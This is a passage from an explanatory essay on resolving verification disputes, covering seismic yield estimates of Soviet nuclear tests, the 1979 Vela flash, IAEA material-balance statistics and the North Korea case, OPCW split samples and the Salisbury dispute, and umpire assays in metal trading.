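The seismic estimate for the Soviet test comes from Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989). They combined P waves with surface waves, using formulas that seismologists had derived before the experiment and so had not adjusted to fit its result. Their estimate is good evidence that the larger bias correction was right. If the bias was 0.45, the Nevada formula with a correction of only 0.2 would have put a 115-kiloton test at about 235 kilotons.

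Sykes and Ekstrom's estimate was uncertain by a factor of 1.62 at 95% confidence, giving a range of roughly 70–183 kilotons. The estimate therefore came within two kilotons of the US team's measurement partly by luck. One explosion could reveal a large bias in the method but could not show that it would always be so accurate.

The Nevada result embarrassed the US government, because its preferred method seemed to show a US violation. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief US negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. This was reasonable, because a reading of 163 kilotons from a method accurate to within 30% is compatible with a true yield well below 150. But US officials had not interpreted high readings of Soviet tests so generously.

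In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991), the seismologist Lynn Sykes found that the relation between magnitude and yield varied even within Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site where the Soviet Union conducted its largest tests after 1976. To estimate yields from P waves to better than a factor of 1.4, analysts had to divide the area into three parts and calibrate each separately.

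Sykes also derived a formula for the site from explosions elsewhere in the world. Soviet scientists had published the yields of three large tests, and these fitted the formula closely even though Sykes had not used them to derive it. This made it less likely that the Soviet figures were false.

### The 1990 protocol

In June 1990, the two governments signed a new protocol that gave each several ways to check the other's tests. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the verifying side could make hydrodynamic measurements on site and record the explosion at three designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and take rock samples to help interpret the seismic waves.

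A Coordinating Group handled the practical arrangements for each test. The two governments raised questions about compliance in a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they could also discuss improvements to the procedures. The commission had no neutral member, so nobody could impose an answer if the two sides continued to disagree about a yield.

The treaty came into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test that October, so the United States never used its new rights to measure a Soviet explosion.

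### Did officials misuse the uncertainty?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. If the United States could not verify a limit of 150 kilotons, it could hardly agree to ban tests altogether. The institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing, which gave them a conflict of interest.

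Their best evidence is that the US government turned down data that would have reduced the uncertainty. In 1987, members of Congress proposed 12 US seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan while criticizing seismologists for lacking such data. The following year, the administration said that comparing stations inside the Soviet Union with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose". A former senior Pentagon official wrote that some people in government valued CORRTEX because of its limits. It requires preparation at a known test site, so it cannot detect secret tests, and time spent negotiating over it delayed a complete ban.

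Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their article's agreement with that study is not independent confirmation. Both worked for organizations that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine's employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, was a private environmental group. Still, their main technical claims rest on evidence from many other seismologists, and the misleading testimony about the factor of two is on record.

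They make a convincing case that officials misrepresented the uncertainty, and a weaker one that this was a single strategy from the start. The reviewers of 1977 may have been overcautious. Whatever the motives of some of its supporters, on-site measurement could establish the yield of a few explosions without relying on the tester's word. Seismologists could then use those explosions to correct the bias in all their other estimates, past and future. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended roughly this combination and saw no need to keep making intrusive measurements once the site was calibrated.

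The dispute also became less heated after the experiment. In February 1990, the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment may have contributed to this, but relations between the two countries were improving anyway.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

Calibration was possible because everyone knew where and when the Soviet tests had taken place, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to cooperate. Neither was true of a flash that a US satellite recorded over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean on 22 September 1979. The satellite was one of the Vela series, built to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Its two light sensors, which differed in sensitivity, both recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion in the air: a short burst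 of light, a dip while the shock wave hides the fireball, and a longer second pulse.

The two sensors were pointed at the same part of the Earth, so a distant flash should have produced readings in a nearly fixed ratio. During the second pulse, the ratio differed from those that Vela satellites had recorded for known explosions.

The White House asked a panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to investigate. In 1980, the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The mismatch between the two sensors' readings suggested a source close to the satellite, which would register differently on each sensor. The panel's preferred explanation was that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The panel also noted the lack of convincing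 evidence of an explosion, such as radioactive fallout.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed and thought a nuclear explosion was more likely. The Naval Research Laboratory pointed to underwater sounds recorded at about the right time. The two light sensors could not settle the question because they were on the same satellite. Debris passing in front of it could have affected both, so the double flash they recorded was weaker evidence than matching recordings from two separate satellites would have been.

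Later research has weakened the panel's argument. In 2017, Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer pointed out that the sensors had also disagreed during the second pulse of every confirmed explosion that the Vela satellites recorded, although the disagreement had begun later in the pulse. The panel also had not presented a model of how meteoroid debris could produce the signal. In 2018, they added evidence that did not depend on the satellite. Thyroids from Australian sheep had contained radioactive iodine, and the sheep could have grazed beneath a plume of fallout from the suspected test. Together with declassified descriptions of the underwater sounds, these findings make a nuclear explosion the more likely explanation. But no state has admitted to a test, and much of the sound data remained secret, so outside researchers could not check it.

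## Nuclear material accounts: operator against inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments do not turn nuclear material from civilian plants into weapons. It applied these checks, called *safeguards*, in 185 states at the end of 2021 (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023, *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*).

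The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material and reports the figures through its government. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure some of the same material themselves. The government and the operator are together the prover, and the IAEA is the verifier. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), also known as INFCIRC/153, sets out their rights and duties. It is the template for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it covers every stage of a disagreement, from a second measurement to a report to the United Nations Security Council.

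### The material balance

An operator's accounts work like a stock-take. For any period, the *material balance* is

MB = I₁ + T_in − T_out − I₂,

where I₁ is the stock at the start, T_in is what arrived, T_out is what left, and I₂ is the stock at the end. With perfect measurements and no losses, the balance would be zero. The Agency calls the actual remainder *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Compute accounting follows the same logic when it subtracts declared work from a data center's total.

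Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and has 204 kg left. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. Whether that matters depends on the uncertainty of the balance. Burr, Bonner and colleagues put the usual alarm threshold at two to three standard deviations in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. If the standard uncertainty is 1% of the year's receipts, or 10 kg, the threshold is 20 to 30 kg and a MUF of 6 kg does not raise an alarm.

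But 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls this a *significant quantity*. In the example, a loss of that size would be only 0.8 standard deviations. Even a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect it only about 20% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time, the plant would need a standard uncertainty of about 2.4 kg.

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Large plants do so about every 10 to 30 days, according to *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016). With monthly balances, the example plant receives about 83 kg per period and the uncertainty is 0.83 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out.

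The operator could instead remove 0.67 kg a month. If the errors are independent from month to month, the uncertainty for the year is 2.9 kg, and the 5% test catches the loss 87% of the time. If the same bias affects every month, the uncertainty is 10 kg again and the chance of detection falls back to 20%.

A more basic weakness is that the balance uses the operator's own figures. An operator that removes 8 kg can report 8 kg more than it has in storage, and the accounts will balance. Only independent measurements can expose the false record. The Agency's glossary calls this falsification "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's and the inspectors' figures. In "diversion into MUF", the operator instead leaves the loss in the balance and counts on it passing as measurement error.

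### Two tests on the same measurements

Inspectors measure a random sample of containers. The true contents vary from container to container, but an IAEA statistics manual (1982) explains that this variation cancels out when inspectors subtract their reading of each container from the operator's.

The operator usually has the better instruments. Operators often analyze samples chemically, while inspectors often use portable detectors that read radiation from outside the container. Burr, Bonner and colleagues put the operator's relative uncertainty at 2% or less, while Burr and colleagues report that the inspector's sometimes exceeds 20%. Much of the tolerance band therefore comes from uncertainty in the inspector's measurements, so the operator cannot narrow it much by measuring more carefully.

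The *item-by-item test* applies the basic compatibility test to one container at a time. It raises an alarm if the operator's figure O exceeds the inspectors' figure I by more than about three standard deviations of the difference.

A second test looks for a pattern across containers. It uses the *difference statistic*

D = N Σ(O − I) / n,

where N is the number of containers in the group and n is the number that the inspectors measured. D scales the average difference up to the whole group, so it estimates how much the operator has overstated the total. If the errors are *additive*, meaning that their size does not depend on the contents, the variance of D is

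σD² = N²(σR²/n + σS²).

Here σR is the random error of a single difference and σS is its systematic error. Each combines the operator's and the inspectors' errors. Measuring more containers shrinks only the first term.

Suppose an operator declares 100 containers of 100 units each, for a total of 10,000, and inspectors measure 30 of the containers, with σR = 10 and σS = 2. Then σD is 100 × √(100/30 + 4), or about 271, and an alarm at three standard deviations requires a difference of about 812.

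| Inspection | σD | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 containers measured | 271 | 812 |
| All 100 containers measured | 224 | 671 |
| 30 containers measured, systematic error halved | 208 | 624 |

Measuring all 100 containers more than triples the work and lowers the threshold by only 17%. Halving the systematic error lowers the threshold by 23% with no extra measurements, so an agency with a limited budget may do better to spend it on calibration.

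In practice, errors often grow with the contents of the container. Burr and colleagues give a formula for this case too. If the contents vary by 50% around the same average, the formula raises σD from 271 to about 286. (The paper prints 310, which does not follow from its formula with the values of N and n that give 271.)

The two tests catch different kinds of cheating. Suppose the operator has removed 1,000 of the 10,000 units but still declares every container full. The table gives the chance of detection when inspectors measure 30 containers and set both alarms at three standard deviations.

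| What the operator did | Item-by-item test | D test |
|---|---|---|
| Took 10 units from every container | 46% | 76% |
| Emptied 10 containers completely | 98% | 63% |

A shortfall of 10 units is only about one standard deviation for a single container, but D adds up the shortfalls from all 30. An empty container fails the item-by-item test if inspectors pick it, and a random sample of 30 misses all ten empty containers only about 2% of the time. D may miss one or two empty containers among correctly declared ones. The false alarm rate is about 4% for 30 separate item tests and 0.13% for D.

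*The effectiveness of sampling plans* likewise finds that D is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many items. It states that the Agency's sampling plans assume only item-by-item tests, and examines whether inspectors could measure fewer items if they also used D.

An operator might also split a diversion, letting part of the loss show in the balance and hiding the rest with false records, so that neither MUF nor D sets off an alarm. The IAEA's manual includes a combined statistic, MUF − D, which uses the inspectors' measurements to correct the operator's balance.

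### Estimating the size of the errors

Both tests depend on σR and σS, which nobody can observe directly. The Agency estimates them from paired operator and inspector measurements made in earlier inspections. *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (Wuester and Norman, 2014) traces this approach to the 1970s and 1980s. Laboratories usually estimate uncertainty by listing each source of error and calculating its effect on the result.

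Within one inspection period, the instruments keep the same calibration, so every difference contains the same systematic error. The scatter among them therefore reveals the random error alone. From one period to the next, the systematic error changes as well, which moves the average difference. With n pairs in each period,

σS² = (variance of the period averages) − σR²/n.

For example, if single differences have a standard deviation of 10, each period has ten pairs, and the period averages have a variance of 14, then σS² is 14 − 100/10 = 4, and σS is 2.

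Analysts can also separate the operator's random error from the inspectors'. The true contents of a container affect both parties' readings, so the covariance of the two sets of readings (how much they rise and fall together) gives the variance of the true contents. Subtracting this from the total variance of one party's readings leaves the variance due to that party's random error.

This separation can fail when there is little data. Burr and colleagues present real measurements of drums of uranium oxide powder, with four operator-inspector pairs in each of three periods. In two of the periods, the inspectors' readings tended to fall as the operator's rose. This gives a negative estimate for the variance of the true contents, although a variance cannot be negative.

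Too few inspection periods also make the tolerance band uncertain. The next table uses the earlier example of 100 containers, where the correct alarm threshold for D is 812. It shows the range that would contain 95% of the estimated thresholds if analysts knew the random error exactly and had to estimate only the systematic error.

| Past inspection periods | Estimated alarm threshold |
|---|---|
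| 2 | 548 to 1,452 |
| 3 | 556 to 1,276 |
| 5 | 586 to 1,141 |
| 10 | 639 to 1,030 |

With a threshold of 548, an honest operator would face false alarms about 2% of the time instead of 0.13%. With a threshold of 1,452, the D test would detect 10 units missing from every container only about 5% of the time. Burr and colleagues conclude from their simulations that two periods with two pairs each are too few. They consider three to five periods with ten pairs each realistic, but that still leaves a wide range.

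The method also assumes that the operator reported its past figures honestly. If the operator had falsified them by different amounts in different periods, the estimated systematic error would be larger and the band for its future declarations wider. Falsifying them by the same amount every period would not add to the scatter, but it would keep the average difference away from zero, which analysts can check.

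### International Target Values

*International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (IAEA, 2022) lists the random and systematic uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions. Both uncertainties are 0.02% for an electronic balance and 1% for the volume of a dilute solution in a process tank.

Analysts at the Agency calculate initial values from more than 30 years of paired measurements. Specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review them and agree on the final values. If there are too few measurements, they can enter provisional values based on technical judgment.

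During the 2010 review, some specialists objected to listing random and systematic errors separately, because laboratories normally report one total uncertainty. The Agency's evaluators answered that they needed both to calculate the uncertainty of a sum. Suppose each of 100 equal volumes has a total uncertainty of 1.4%. If all of it is random, the sum has an uncertainty of 0.14%. If half the variance is systematic and shared by all the measurements, the sum has an uncertainty of about 1%. The specialists agreed to list the total alongside the two components, and later work showed that the two approaches were mathematically equivalent.

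The target values make it harder for a prover to widen its tolerance band by using poor instruments. The model agreement requires an operator's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. The target values are goals rather than legal requirements, so missing one is not automatically a breach, but it gives inspectors a reason to ask for an explanation. People from the plants help set the values, which makes them likely to be achievable but also gives operators some influence over how much error the Agency tolerates.

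### Following up an alarm

Pacific Northwest Lab's *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* says that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes, and that the follow-up is meant to determine their significance.

The Agency distinguishes two classes of finding. A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. An *anomaly* is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that keeps the Agency from ruling out diversion. Examples include a broken seal, refused access, and an unresolved discrepancy of at least one significant quantity.

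The model agreement gives inspectors several ways to look for the cause:

1. **Check the records.** The IAEA's manual separates an *error*, a difference between the measured and the true value, from a *mistake*, where somebody reports a value different from the one measured. The statistical tests allow only for errors, so a misplaced digit can cause an alarm that no tolerance band would explain. The Agency can ask the state to clarify any report, and the state can correct an entry as long as it identifies the entry it is changing.
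2. **Check the instruments.** Inspectors can examine calibration records, watch the operator calibrate its equipment, and arrange for it to use suitable reference standards.
3. **Measure again.** Inspectors can arrange for extra measurements and samples, or use their own equipment. For member states, the Agency pays for the extra measurements, so an honest operator does not have to bear the cost of the verifier's doubts.
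4. **Look for unmeasured losses.** Material can end up in waste or get lost by accident. The operator has to record what it did to find the cause and size of such losses, and inspectors can check its explanation.

If routine inspections and the state's explanations are not enough, the Agency can request a *special inspection*, which may include places that inspectors do not normally visit. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, or to arbitration.

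The model agreement sets no deadline for resolving a discrepancy, but it requires the parties to consult "forthwith" when a special inspection may be needed. Regular accounting reports are due within 30 days of the end of the month or of the stock-take they cover. The practical limit is how quickly a state could turn the missing material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA's glossary estimates 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. A second laboratory analysis that takes two months might therefore come too late to prevent anything, even if it identified the discrepancy correctly.

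In urgent cases, the Board can order the state to act "without delay", even if a dispute procedure is under way. If the Board finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no ...", it can report the matter to the Security Council, but it must first give the state every reasonable chance to provide reassurance.

The wording of that finding lets the Board act on a lack of assurance alone, without claiming that diversion probably took place. This puts the burden of doubt on the prover, much as a guard band below a legal limit does. It also avoids the mistake US officials made when they called Soviet violations "likely" because they could not verify compliance.

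Fisher and Mayhew object that the wording is too broad to define non-compliance. In a war zone, for example, inspectors might be unable to reach a plant through no fault of its operator. The Board therefore has discretion over whether to report. It has sometimes found a violation without referring the state to the Security Council, apparently because the state cooperated, explained the problem quickly, or had done little to cause concern.

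### North Korea, 1992–1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. It said it had separated the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and used them to work out when the reprocessing happened. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. There are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of remaining plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years, and about 16 after three.

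The results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 instead of a single one in 1990. The waste and the declared plutonium also contained different mixtures of plutonium isotopes, which should have matched if both had come from the same operation. North Korean officials said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the later waste, but the Agency was not satisfied with this explanation.

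The inspectors had found signs of plutonium that was missing from the accounts altogether, rather than a container that was lighter than declared, so neither the item-by-item test nor D could have measured the shortfall. The inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium there was, and the Agency said it might be grams or kilograms.

Waste from the earlier operations could have narrowed that range. The Agency suspected that two sites near the plant held such waste and wanted to examine them. US satellite photographs suggested that someone had tried to disguise one of the sites. North Korea said that both were military sites unconnected with its nuclear program, and it objected to the Agency's use of another country's intelligence.

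In February 1993, the Agency's head, Hans Blix, formally requested special inspections of the two sites. When North Korea refused, the Board declared on 25 February that access was "essential and urgent", the wording that allows it under the safeguards agreement to demand action without waiting for any dispute procedure to finish. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found that the Agency could not verify that no diversion had occurred, and reported North Korea to the Security Council.

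The Security Council had no better access to the waste than the inspectors did. In May 1993, it called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still did not open the two sites.

The fuel rods still in the reactor at Yongbyon were another source of evidence. They carried traces of how long they had been in use, so measuring a well-chosen set could have shown whether North Korea had replaced earlier fuel and how much plutonium that fuel could have contained. But in May and June 1994, North Korea removed the rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed. It also mixed them up, so inspectors could not tell where in the reactor each had been. The Agency reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from the fuel.

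In October 1994, the United States and North Korea reached a political settlement, the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for two new power reactors and fuel oil. The deal left the original discrepancy over past plutonium unresolved, and North Korea did not have to settle it until much of the work on the new reactors was complete.

A similar discrepancy ended differently in Romania, where the state cooperated. In 1992, its new government asked for a special inspection because it suspected that the previous regime had secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985. The Board reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". As of 2023, according to Fisher and Mayhew, the Agency had not invoked its right to a special inspection since North Korea's refusal, because the procedure had become so politicized. States may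 now see a request for a special inspection as an accusation, which would make it harder to use these inspections to clear up honest misunderstandings.

### Arbitration and its limits

The model agreement lets either the state or the Agency take a dispute over its interpretation or application to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose a third as chair. If a side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, or the first two have not agreed on a chair within a further 30 days, either party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Decisions require the support of two arbitrators and bind both sides.

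Arbitrators cannot hear disputes about the Board's findings on diversion or about any action it takes because of them. The negotiators of the model agreement debated whether to allow such cases and decided to leave them to the Board. A tribunal could therefore decide whether an operator's measurement system meets the required standard, or whether inspectors have a right to visit a certain building, but it could not overturn a finding that the Agency is unable to rule out diversion.

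Nobody had used the arbitration procedure when Fisher and Mayhew wrote in 2023. By then, the Agency had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. Fisher and Mayhew argue that arbitration was impossible in all six cases because they concerned possible diversion. This may be slightly overstated, because the exclusion applies only once the Board has made its finding, and the model agreement expressly sends disagreements about extra access to the Board or to arbitrators. Before April 1993, North Korea could have tried to bring its dispute over the two sites to a tribunal. But the Board could still have demanded access in the meantime, and the tribunal could not have reviewed a finding against North Korea.

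Another obstacle is that arbitration is slow. Forming a tribunal can take more than 60 days if one side delays at every step, while the Agency estimates that turning pure plutonium compounds into bomb parts takes one to three weeks. Arbitration is better suited to slower disputes, such as the case Fisher and Mayhew suggest, in which a state obstructs inspectors over a long period without any sign of diversion.

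Both sides also have reasons to avoid being the first to turn to a tribunal. If the Agency lost, its credibility would suffer, and other states might start cases merely to cause delay. A state that lost might look unreasonable and face more trouble at the Board. Fisher and Mayhew therefore expect the Agency and governments to exhaust private diplomacy first.

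## Split samples and a third laboratory

A third laboratory can settle some disputes over a measurement without an arbitration tribunal, provided some of the original material is left to test. Chemical weapons inspectors and metal traders therefore divide each sample before any dispute arises and keep part of it in reserve. Metal traders also agree beforehand on a formula that turns three different results into one.

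### Dividing a chemical sample

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) obtain samples at sites such as chemical plants. Representatives of the plant or its government normally take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The inspectors may take it themselves only if the hosts have agreed in advance. The inspected state can keep a portion of every sample and watch any on-site analysis.

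According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, the inspectors split each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, and the state and the inspectors hold another jointly. Two are for analysis on site, and four are in reserve for outside laboratories. The jointly held portion is useful if tests of the others disagree, because neither side could have altered it alone. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* also describes eight portions, but with five in reserve and no mention of a joint one.

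Inspectors also keep a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has held the sample. It can't show what happened to the sample before the record began. After an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, OPCW (2018) reported that its team had collected all its environmental samples there itself, with Syrian officials present. But the team also gathered or received samples in a neighboring country. For any that other people handed over, the team's record could not show what had happened to them earlier.

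On site, inspectors use a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and compares each with a reference library. It can detect a banned chemical at concentrations as low as 1–10 parts per million, but it cannot measure how much is present. To protect trade secrets, its software displays only the chemicals the inspectors are looking for. The Bureau of Industry and Security also proposes that the plant first analyze a sample from the same point without the inspectors. This gives an independent result to compare with theirs, but it gives a plant with something to hide more time to prepare an explanation.

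If the results on site are unclear, the inspectors can send portions to outside laboratories. The OPCW's Director-General chooses at least two from a list of *designated laboratories* to analyze them. However, US law forbids samples from American plants to leave the country. In 2006, the United States had two designated laboratories, one belonging to the Army and the other at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Using both would have protected against a mistake by one, but both worked for the government under inspection.

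The annex has no rule for resolving a disagreement between two laboratories. Averaging their results would not help, because the laboratories are answering a yes-or-no question. The OPCW has to include both results in the inspection report, with details of the laboratories' equipment and methods, and attach any comments from the inspected state. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. If that does not resolve them, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments. The Director-General could presumably send a reserved portion of the sample to a third laboratory first, since the annex sets only a minimum of two, but the annex does not require it.

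### Testing the laboratories in advance

A state that dislikes a result can always question the laboratory's competence. The OPCW tries to establish that competence beforehand with *proficiency tests*, in which laboratories analyze samples whose contents the organizers know. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists sample processing, analysis, chain of custody and reporting among the skills tested.

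To designate a laboratory, the OPCW requires that it have outside accreditation, have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and have performed successfully in its last three. Two A grades and one B are enough to meet the last requirement (OPCW, 2022). A designated laboratory that fails a test may be suspended or lose its designation, and in either case it stops receiving real samples. In March 2026, there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries (OPCW, 2026).

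In conference slides on the tests, Atas explains that a laboratory earns an A only if it identifies every chemical the organizers added, with enough data to support each identification. A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there or misses the 15-day deadline. Failing laboratories for false positives seems sensible, since a wrong accusation against a state could do a great deal of damage. The annex's timetable is even tighter than the test's, giving inspectors only ten days after an inspection to prepare the final report.

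According to LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a laboratory receives a real sample in one of three unidentified containers, and the other two hold a control and a blank. If the laboratory reports a banned chemical in the blank, it has contaminated the material or made a mistake. The control has known contents, so it shows whether the laboratory can detect chemicals that are present.

### The Salisbury samples

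In April 2018, one of these controls became part of a public dispute. The former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a police officer had fallen ill in Salisbury, England, the month before. Britain identified the cause as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. Britain also asked the OPCW to check the identification.

Four designated laboratories took part, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. Two found evidence of a toxic chemical in samples from the patients, and the other two found it in environmental samples. Their results matched the British identification. The OPCW team noted that the chemical was very pure.

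The OPCW does not normally reveal which laboratories it has used, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named one, the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. He said that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent once held by NATO countries, along with a chemical used to make it, and that the OPCW had left this out of its report. Lavrov acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, but considered it suspicious that so much of it was still intact weeks after the poisoning.

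The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that the BZ ingredient came from a control sample that the organization's own laboratory had prepared. The designated laboratories had found no other toxic chemical in the samples from Salisbury.

The OPCW's explanation is more convincing. The OPCW routinely uses control samples, and a BZ ingredient in one container would not undermine the finding of A-234, which Lavrov also reported. But the laboratories' full reports were confidential, so the public could not check either account. Russia could not test the samples itself, because the right to keep a portion belongs to the inspected state, and the OPCW had taken these samples in Britain. No laboratory could settle the two governments' main disagreement, which was about who had used the nerve agent.

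### Splitting limits and umpires

Metal traders face a simpler question, since they only need to know how much metal a shipment contains. They measure this with an *assay*, and small differences between assays can be expensive. The London Bullion Market Association's *Variances in Metal Accounting* describes a typical daily shipment of platinum, palladium and other metals worth $550,000. The contract allowed the assays to differ by 6–12%, depending on the metal, which put about $17,600 at risk for each side.

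The usual procedure, as LBMA's *The Elephant in the Room* explains, is to split one sample into three parts, one each for the buyer, the seller and an *umpire laboratory*. The buyer and seller test their parts separately and exchange results at the same time, so neither can adjust its figure to the other's. If the results differ by no more than an agreed *splitting limit*, they use the average. Otherwise, the umpire tests the third part.

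Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* reproduces the terms of a Gold Resource contract with a splitting limit of 0.5 percentage points for copper. Once the umpire has reported, the contract uses this formula:

- If the umpire's result falls between the other two, the final figure is the average of the umpire's result and the nearer party's.
- If it falls outside them, the final figure is the middle one of the three.
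- If it equals one party's result or lies exactly halfway between them, the umpire's result is final.

The party further from the umpire pays for the umpire's assay. If both are equally far away, they share the cost.

Suppose a shipment has a dry weight of 1,000 tonnes and copper costs $10,000 a tonne. The seller reports 25.9% copper and the buyer 25.1%. The gap of 0.8 points exceeds the limit, so the umpire tests the reserved part and finds 25.3%. That is closer to the buyer's result, so the final figure is the average of 25.3% and 25.1%, or 25.2%. The buyer pays for 252 tonnes of copper, or $2.52 million before other charges. This is $30,000 less than if the two parties had averaged their own results, and the seller also has to pay the umpire.

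If the umpire had made a gross error and reported 35.3%, the final figure would have been the seller's 25.9%. The formula never gives a result outside the range of the two parties' figures, which limits the damage a careless or corrupt umpire can do.

Other traders use slightly different formulas. Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) adopts the umpire's figure whenever it falls between the other two, which would give 25.3% in the example. The refiner Valcambi uses the nearer party's figure if the umpire's result is outside that range, and this is always the middle of the three figures.

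Contracts also address delay by one party. Under the Gold Resource terms, a party that is ready to exchange results after 45 days can notify the other. If it hears nothing for another 15 days, its result becomes binding unless there was fraud or an obvious error. A Solaris Resources contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts* likewise makes one party's result conclusive if the other fails to provide one. That contract also lets either party ask to change the splitting limits, and referees can decide if the parties disagree.

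### Does exaggeration pay?

Spectroscopy World says that a party may submit any figure it likes, but that a party that tries to skew the result in its favor is almost certain to suffer a heavy penalty. This is true of large exaggerations, but small ones can be profitable. In the next table, the shipment contains 25.3% copper, the umpire would measure it correctly, and the buyer reports 25.1%.

| Seller reports | Difference | Final figure | Umpire's fee |
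|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% (the truth) | 0.2 | 25.20% | None |
| 25.6% | 0.5 | 25.35% | None |
| 25.9% | 0.8 | 25.20% | Seller pays |

If the seller reports 25.9%, it gets the same copper payment as an honest seller and also has to pay the umpire. A report of 25.6% stays within the splitting limit and earns it an extra $15,000. This is risky because the two sides exchange results simultaneously, so the seller does not know the buyer's figure. A narrower limit also reduces how far the seller can exaggerate without triggering an umpire assay. The Solaris Resources contract has a limit of 0.2 points for copper, so a report of 25.6% would have gone to an umpire.

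Small exaggerations are easier to detect over many shipments, since random errors should fall in both directions. *Precision and Bias For Settlements* recommends that mines and smelters monitor the differences between their assays for this kind of bias, which it describes as a major source of financial risk.

Economists have studied a similar problem in *final-offer arbitration*, where the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged. Gabuthy (2014) writes that earlier researchers generally preferred this to letting the arbitrator choose any result, because it pushes the two sides toward agreement. In Gabuthy's model, however, an arbitrator who can choose any result does better when an accurate decision is very valuable to society, or when the parties are about equally able to inflate their claims. The metals formulas fall between these two systems, since the umpire contributes a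 measurement but the parties' own figures still affect the outcome.

### Choosing the splitting limit

Traders often negotiate the splitting limit without considering how accurately anyone can measure the material. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, a presentation from the refiner Asahi, recommends checking it against

limit = t × S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

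where S is the standard deviation of a single assay, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of assays that each side averages, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables. This is a version of the compatibility test for two readings, with both laboratories assumed to be equally precise.

Murray compared gold from two mines owned by the same company. One mine's gold contained much more arsenic and lead, which made repeated assays vary about seven times as much. The contracts still used the same splitting limit for both mines.

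| Material | Sent to umpire at the agreed limit of 0.10% | Limit from the formula | Sent to umpire at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in arsenic and lead | 27% | 0.32% | 8% |
| Low in arsenic and lead | 5% | 0.064% | 12% |

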